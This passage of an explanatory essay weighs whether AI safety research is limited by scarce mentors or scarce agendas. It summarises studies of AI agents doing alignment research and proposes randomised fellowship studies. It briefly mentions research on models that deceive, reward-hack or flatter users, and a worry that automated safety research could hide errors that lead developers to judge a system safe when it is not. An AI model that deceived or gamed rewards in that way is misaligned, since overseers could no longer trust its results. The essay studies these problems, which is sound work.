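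| Question | Answer that suggests mentor scarcity | Answer that suggests agenda scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| If a capable junior joined tomorrow on someone else's budget, what would they work on? | Names a useful project at once but can't say who would supervise it | Has to invent something |
| Which of your projects has nobody started, and what would we lose if nobody ever did? | Gives a long list with clear losses | Gives a short list, or one that nobody would miss |
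| Of the hours you spent with juniors last week, how many went on working out what they should do next? | Few; most went on technique and feedback | Most |
| Would you hire a good manager with no research ideas, or someone with an excellent idea who won't manage anyone? | The manager | The person with the idea |
| Which agendas at other organisations should double in size? | Most of them | Very few |

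The question about hours is meant to identify cases where a poor agenda slows supervision. The question about other organisations covers leaders who have plenty of projects themselves but think most other research is useless. Interviewers should also put versions of these questions to former fellows, people who have left the field and people who tried to found an organisation and gave up.

### When AI agents run the experiments

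AI agents, language models set up to carry out long tasks by themselves, can now do much of the work that employers want from iterators. Somebody still has to choose the question and judge the answer, so making experiments easier to run could worsen either the shortage of research agendas or the shortage of mentors.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on problems with clear measures of success. The study, from Anthropic and its fellowship, covered ten ways models misbehave, such as deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small model, tried them and shared the results. They continued for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving.

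A separate program scored each method on three to five benchmarks by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% on a test would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

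For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Excluding the cost of training and testing the models, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, at about $4 an hour each, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working for eight hours at $150 an hour.

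Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that agents don't need an experienced researcher to suggest a method, but it doesn't show that they can do without an agenda, because people had already chosen the problems and benchmarks, and all the agents could read the existing literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, which built on a 2023 paper. The agents were, in effect, very fast iterators. Chen and colleagues point out that if nobody has built a benchmark for a problem, agents have nothing to improve.

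Agents did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions from two unpublished conference papers to agents that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differs from the data a model expects. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, plus computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the results out of six, as conference reviewers would, and gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

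The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they gave up on good ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

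These agents had a research question and could run experiments easily, but they handled disappointing results badly. Mentors help junior researchers with this, so the agents' difficulty suggests that supervision remains valuable when execution is easy. No experienced researcher guided the agents' choices during the runs, so the runs don't show that supervision would have prevented the papers' failures.

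Two papers are also a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon undergo runaway self-improvement. The team saw similar failures when it repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it plans to test newer models.

Agents can also choose their own questions, though there is less evidence on how well they do it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports reviews by two AI models of five papers by such agents. The models' average scores were 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the model judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. Human experts might have given higher or lower scores. If the scores are roughly right, these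 agents can produce plenty of small, sound projects but can't yet be relied on for research agendas.

### What cheaper experiments make scarce

Agents could increase research output without making room for more juniors. Suppose a mentor has six hours a week, and each junior produces one result a week, which takes an hour of help with code and half an hour of discussion. The mentor can take four juniors, who produce four results a week. If agents take over the coding and each junior still produces one result, the mentor can take twelve juniors. But if each junior now produces four results, discussing them takes two hours, and the mentor can take only three juniors, who produce twelve results a week.

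Those three juniors produce twelve results a week, three times as many as before, even though the mentor supervises one fewer junior. They also use up the agenda's list of experiments three times as fast. Faster execution can therefore strain both mentors' time and the supply of projects.

Whether agendas or mentors are the tighter limit probably depends on how easily someone can check the results. With a good benchmark, people do most of the judging once, when they build it, and AI agents can then test hundreds of methods. The next shortage is then likely to be of problems worth measuring, which is a shortage of agendas. Most technical organisations in MATS's 2025 study similarly expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments.

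Without a good benchmark, judging results is likely to be the harder part. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry that automated research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers might then wrongly conclude that a system was safe. To address this, the field would need people who can tell whether a result is true and whether it matters, and hiring people to keep projects on schedule wouldn't meet that need. Many senior researchers make these judgments as part of mentoring, but judging results is a narrower skill than supervision, and fewer people probably have it.

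Agents may also change how people acquire that skill. In 2024, MATS wrote that iterators develop research taste by running many experiments and discussing them with others. The organisations it interviewed in 2025 expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. If juniors run fewer experiments, the field may train fewer people who can later judge results or set agendas. But a junior who directs agents will see many more results in a year and might learn faster. None of these studies tested juniors working with agents, so they don't show which effect is larger.

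## Designing a study that could separate the two

A fellowship or funder could test the two diagnoses by giving some juniors only a mentor and others only a research question, then comparing how much useful work each group does. AI safety programmes have published no study like this, but economists and research funders have run parts of it in other fields.

### Four groups

The cleanest design randomly assigns juniors to four groups. One group gets a mentor and a ready-made question, one gets only a mentor, one only a question, and one neither. Everyone has the same stipend, computing budget and time (six months, say), so these can't explain a difference between the groups. Everyone is also free to look for whatever the study hasn't provided, because the two diagnoses differ on whether a mentor or a question is harder to find.

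The table shows the share of each group that would do useful research. The percentages are invented, with 80% for juniors who have or can find both inputs and 60% for those who can't.

| What is scarce | Neither | Question only | Mentor only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Agendas | 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Mentors and agendas | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Neither | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

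The most informative comparison is between the mentor-only and question-only groups, because the two diagnoses predict opposite results. If all four groups do equally badly, the juniors probably lacked something else, such as training.

It will be difficult to keep the mentor-only group free of ready-made questions, because mentors usually bring their own. The organisers could let mentors criticise a junior researcher's ideas but not propose any. Some mentors will drop hints anyway, so the organisers should record who first suggested each question and compare the question with the mentor's earlier papers. If most of the group ends up working on its mentors' usual topics, it was getting research questions as well as mentoring.

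The question-only group's results depend on the quality of the questions. A weak list would make agendas look unimportant even if good ones were badly needed. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) suggests that quality is hard to judge in advance. To test whether AI-written research ideas were as good as human ones, the study assigned researchers random ideas within their preferred topics and didn't let them change the core method. Experts' earlier ratings of the ideas were mostly only weakly related to reviewers' ratings of the finished projects. It would therefore be safer to hand out many questions from many researchers than a few that a panel liked. Some should come from people who think today's popular agendas miss the hard part of the problem.

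The same experiment suggests that people will work seriously on a question someone else chose. Of the 66 researchers who started, 43 finished, spending an average of 103 hours on their project. Only one of the others left because the idea was too vague. But these were experienced researchers, averaging about 15 papers each, so junior researchers might struggle more.

### How many people it would take

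Researchers usually plan a study so that chance alone would produce a positive result 5% of the time, and a real effect of the expected size would show up 80% of the time. To compare two groups with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For 80% against 60%, that comes to 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 79 people.

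| What the study tests | Per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor only against question only, 80% and 60% | 79 | 158 |
| Mentor only against question only, 70% and 60% | 353 | 706 |
| All four groups, interaction of 20 points | 157 | 628 |

The *interaction* is how much more a mentor helps juniors who have a question than juniors who don't. In the table of predictions, it is 20 points when mentors and agendas are both scarce and zero in the other rows. Estimating it takes four uncertain percentages instead of two, so the study needs twice as many groups, each twice as large. That is roughly 630 people, enough to fill five MATS cohorts of 126 offers. At three cohorts a year, recruiting them would take more than a year and a half.

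A funder who mainly wants to know which shortage is worse doesn't need to estimate the interaction. The mentor-only and question-only groups would be enough. Together they would need 158 people, fewer than the 189 whom streams ranked for summer 2026, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. But equal results could mean that both inputs are scarce or that neither is. Adding the other two groups at the same size would bring the total to 316 and give a rough idea of which is true.

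The study should count people who drop out as not having done useful research. Leaving out juniors who give up after failing to find a supervisor would hide the shortage of mentors.

Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for finishing, or about $2,700 for a typical project. Paying 158 people at that rate would cost roughly $420,000, plus computing and the mentors' time. Supporting them for twelve weeks at MATS's maximum rates for stipends and computing would cost nearly $10 million, although a programme using its existing fellows would already be paying for many of them.

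### Following up the waitlist

Several cheaper studies could start sooner. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants just above and just below a programme's cut-off, a method called *regression discontinuity*. Ability should change only gradually with application score, so a sudden jump in later success at the cut-off is probably due to the programme. Programmes already have the scores, and they could use LinkedIn to find out who works full time on AI safety eighteen months later. Thomas-Walters says programmes would need applicants' consent or a documented legal assessment before using their data for research, because they supplied it to apply.

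She thinks most programmes are too small to do this alone. With 126 people offered places and 63 on the waitlist, MATS could reliably detect only differences of about 19 percentage points or more, such as 80% against 61%. Groups near a cut-off are even smaller, so they give very imprecise estimates. MATS let 14 people through for their coding scores, and its *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 61% for the share of them whom streams ranked.

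Fellows get a mentor and a question together, so their success would fit either a shortage of mentors or a shortage of research agendas. MATS could send a vetted question to a random half of its waitlist and see whether it helps, but a trial with 63 people would probably miss any benefit smaller than about 30 points. To detect smaller benefits, several programmes would have to combine their waitlists.

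Streams also ranked the waitlisted applicants lower, so those applicants may have been weaker from the start. MATS could check this among its own fellows. If the fellows whom streams ranked highest do much better than the ones who only just got in, ability probably explains some of the gap between fellows and waitlisted applicants.

### A lottery among near-equals

A lottery avoids the difference in ability. Each stream would list everyone it was willing to supervise and take its clear favourites, and the organisers would draw lots for the remaining places. If MATS had made 60 of its 126 offers in the usual way and drawn the other 66 from the remaining 129 people on the lists, comparing the winners and losers of the draw could have detected a difference of about 23 percentage points.

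MATS might not lose much by this, because its scores don't separate the finalists very well. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that when a stream ranked one finalist and no stream ranked another, the ranked finalist had the higher combined application score 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among 87 people who took a work test designed by Anthropic, the score had almost no correlation with the results (0.05), though all of them had already passed the earlier filters.

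Awarding ordinary fellowships by lottery would still test the effects of mentors and research questions together. A study could separate them by placing the winners in mentored streams where fellows choose their own project, and giving the losers a ready-made question and the same stipend but no mentor.

Mentors may object to random selection. When a commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit suggested randomising one MATS cohort, Kidd replied that mentors are volunteers who want to choose the people they supervise. He also thought that AI was advancing too quickly to risk choosing even slightly worse fellows, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Drawing lots only among people the mentors had already approved would partly answer the objection about choice. If mentors still disliked it, they would probably withdraw or approve far fewer people. More modestly, ML4Good,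 which provides AI safety courses, said it would aim to publish a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants for its next cohort.

Announcing a lottery can also change who applies. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, awards its small grants by lottery among the applications that pass a quality check. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. Thomas, Barnett and Emond, in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, found an especially large rise among Asian and British Asian applicants. Results from a lottery round may therefore not apply to earlier rounds. A fellowship could check for this by comparing application numbers and scores with the previous year's.

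The academy's chief executive said rejected applicants had become more accepting of the draw's outcome, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

### What other fields have learned

In its 2025–26 grant lottery, the British Academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications. If about 60% passed the quality check, as in earlier rounds, roughly 720 people entered the draw, enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The British Academy (2025) has extended the trial to 2028 to analyse longer-term research outcomes.

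A smaller lottery in New Zealand was much less informative. The country's Health Research Council began drawing lots among shortlisted applicants in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of them for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, but the 95% interval ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so funding could have reduced publications by a third or raised them by more than a third. An AI safety lottery of that size might be just as inconclusive, and people could easily misread the result as evidence that mentoring doesn't work.

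The best precedent for randomised mentoring comes from economics. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) studied a two-day workshop that brought small groups of junior women together with one or two senior economists. The workshop had too many applicants, so the organisers chose participants at random within each research area. After 4 to 14 years, taking part had raised the chance of holding a tenured or tenure-track job by 11 percentage points.

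Each participant had circulated a paper or similar work beforehand, so the women already had research questions. In the four-group design, this is closest to comparing juniors who have both a question and a mentor with juniors who have only a question. But economics professors differ from newcomers to AI safety, and the workshop provided peers as well as mentors, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of supervision.

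Of the 163 women in the study's control group, 42 applied again and 28 eventually got in. Ginther and colleagues therefore estimated the effect using each woman's original random assignment. In AI safety, people who lose a draw could easily join another fellowship, and some would find supervision even without one. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done otherwise, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% mentioned it with one. If 17% of the control group got an equivalent place elsewhere, the same share as got in later in the economics trial, a true benefit of 20 points would appear as about 17. The organisers should ask everyone in both groups how many hours of supervision they received.

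### Publishing agendas in random order

A funder could also randomise agendas instead of people. Suppose researchers write twelve agendas but don't offer to supervise anyone. The funder publishes six, chosen at random, in January and the rest in July. In between, it searches papers and forums for newcomers working on any of the twelve topics. The published topics should gain more useful work than the others if agendas are scarce, but there should be little difference if mentors are scarce.

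The main flaw is that a published agenda may attract only people who would have done equally useful work on something else. The published topics would look successful, but absorption wouldn't rise. The funder could detect this by asking newcomers what they had planned to work on and by checking whether work on neighbouring topics fell.

Twelve agendas are also a small sample, however many people respond. A single agenda that becomes fashionable and attracts thirty newcomers could determine the result. More agendas would reduce this risk, and with enough of them the funder could assign mentors to a random half and test for both shortages.

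### Asking rejected mentors

The cheapest study would be to ask mentors rejected by a programme what their projects lacked, since MATS's published scores don't make this clear. Each rejected mentor could describe three projects they would have offered. Graders would then compare these with accepted mentors' projects, without knowing which were which. If the rejected mentors' projects were just as good, weak agendas probably weren't the main reason for rejection.

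People often don't know why a committee rejected them, and few like to admit that their ideas were weak. To check rejected mentors' explanations, MATS could have its advisers score supervision and research direction separately during selection. If the mentors mostly blame a lack of places but the advisers gave their projects low marks, the mentors' explanations are unreliable.

The advisers' scores have problems too. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit had run a technical hiring round that failed because panel members disagreed about what made a strong candidate, and the final score hid their disagreement. Asking each MATS adviser to write down their criteria independently would show whether they had disagreed too.

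### Choosing what to measure

All these studies need a definition of useful research, and the organisers should publish it before they see any results. The choice of definition can change the conclusion. For example, the economics workshop clearly raised women's chances of tenure at a top-50 institution, but it had no clear effect on their chances of having tenure anywhere.

The choice of outcome also determines how large and slow the study will be. In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) worked through a hypothetical trial comparing a funding lottery with an ordinary committee by how much the funded medical research helped patients. A single large funder would need about seven years to award the grants, and the final results would arrive around year 17. They suggest that funders pool their trials or choose outcomes that appear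 sooner.

Publications are easy to count, but they would favour the groups with mentors, because mentors encourage write-ups and sometimes co-write them. A study that relied on publications should also include a second count that leaves out papers a mentor co-wrote. If the mentored groups' lead disappears in that count, it may have come more from help with publishing than from better research.

Jobs matter for absorption, and Thomas-Walters would make full-time AI safety work the main outcome. But a mentor's reference can help a junior get hired even if the research was poor, and many alumni surveyed by MATS credited references or a stronger CV. If the mentored groups get more jobs but their research is no better, references are the likely cause. The organisers could reduce this effect by giving everyone who reached the draw the same certificate. A new hire may also take a job that someone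 equally good would have filled, so the organisers should ask employers what they would have done without that applicant.

*Blind expert grading* assesses the research itself. Si and colleagues paid 58 reviewers $50 a review, and each project received four or five reviews. At that price, four reviews for each of 158 projects would cost about $32,000. Reviewers may reward polished writing or their favourite topics. They may also recognise a mentor's style, so the organisers should ask them to guess which group each junior was in. If they guess right much more often than chance, the grading wasn't really blind. Some reviewers should be sceptical of mainstream agendas, and the organisers should report their grades separately. If the mentor-only group scores higher with one set of reviewers and the question-only group scores higher with the other, the two sets disagree about what counts as useful.

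If the organisers compared average grades instead of success rates, they would need about 98 people per group to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. They would need only about 78 per group if they also measured everyone's ability at the start and that score explained 20% of the variation in later grades. About 394 MATS finalists have already taken a test that could measure starting ability, described in MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. MATS flagged some of them for misusing AI tools, so the organisers should supervise the test.

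Use by other researchers is the best sign that work was worth doing, but it takes years to appear, and a mentor's friends and colleagues may cite a junior researcher out of familiarity. The study could partly correct for this bias by counting only people outside the mentor's circle who build on the result, reuse the code or act on the findings.

Blind grades of finished work are probably the best main outcome, because they are available within months and don't depend on references. Two years later, the organisers could check whether outsiders had used the highest-graded projects more than the rest. If they hadn't, the grades were a poor measure.

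None of these measures works well for rare successes. Another commenter on the audit suggested that one person in a cohort of 60 might produce about half of the cohort's impact. A group of 79 would then contain only one or two such people, and which group they were in would be largely chance. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field without help. If she's right, missing them matters less for judging what a programme adds, but a study of this size couldn't confirm her claim.
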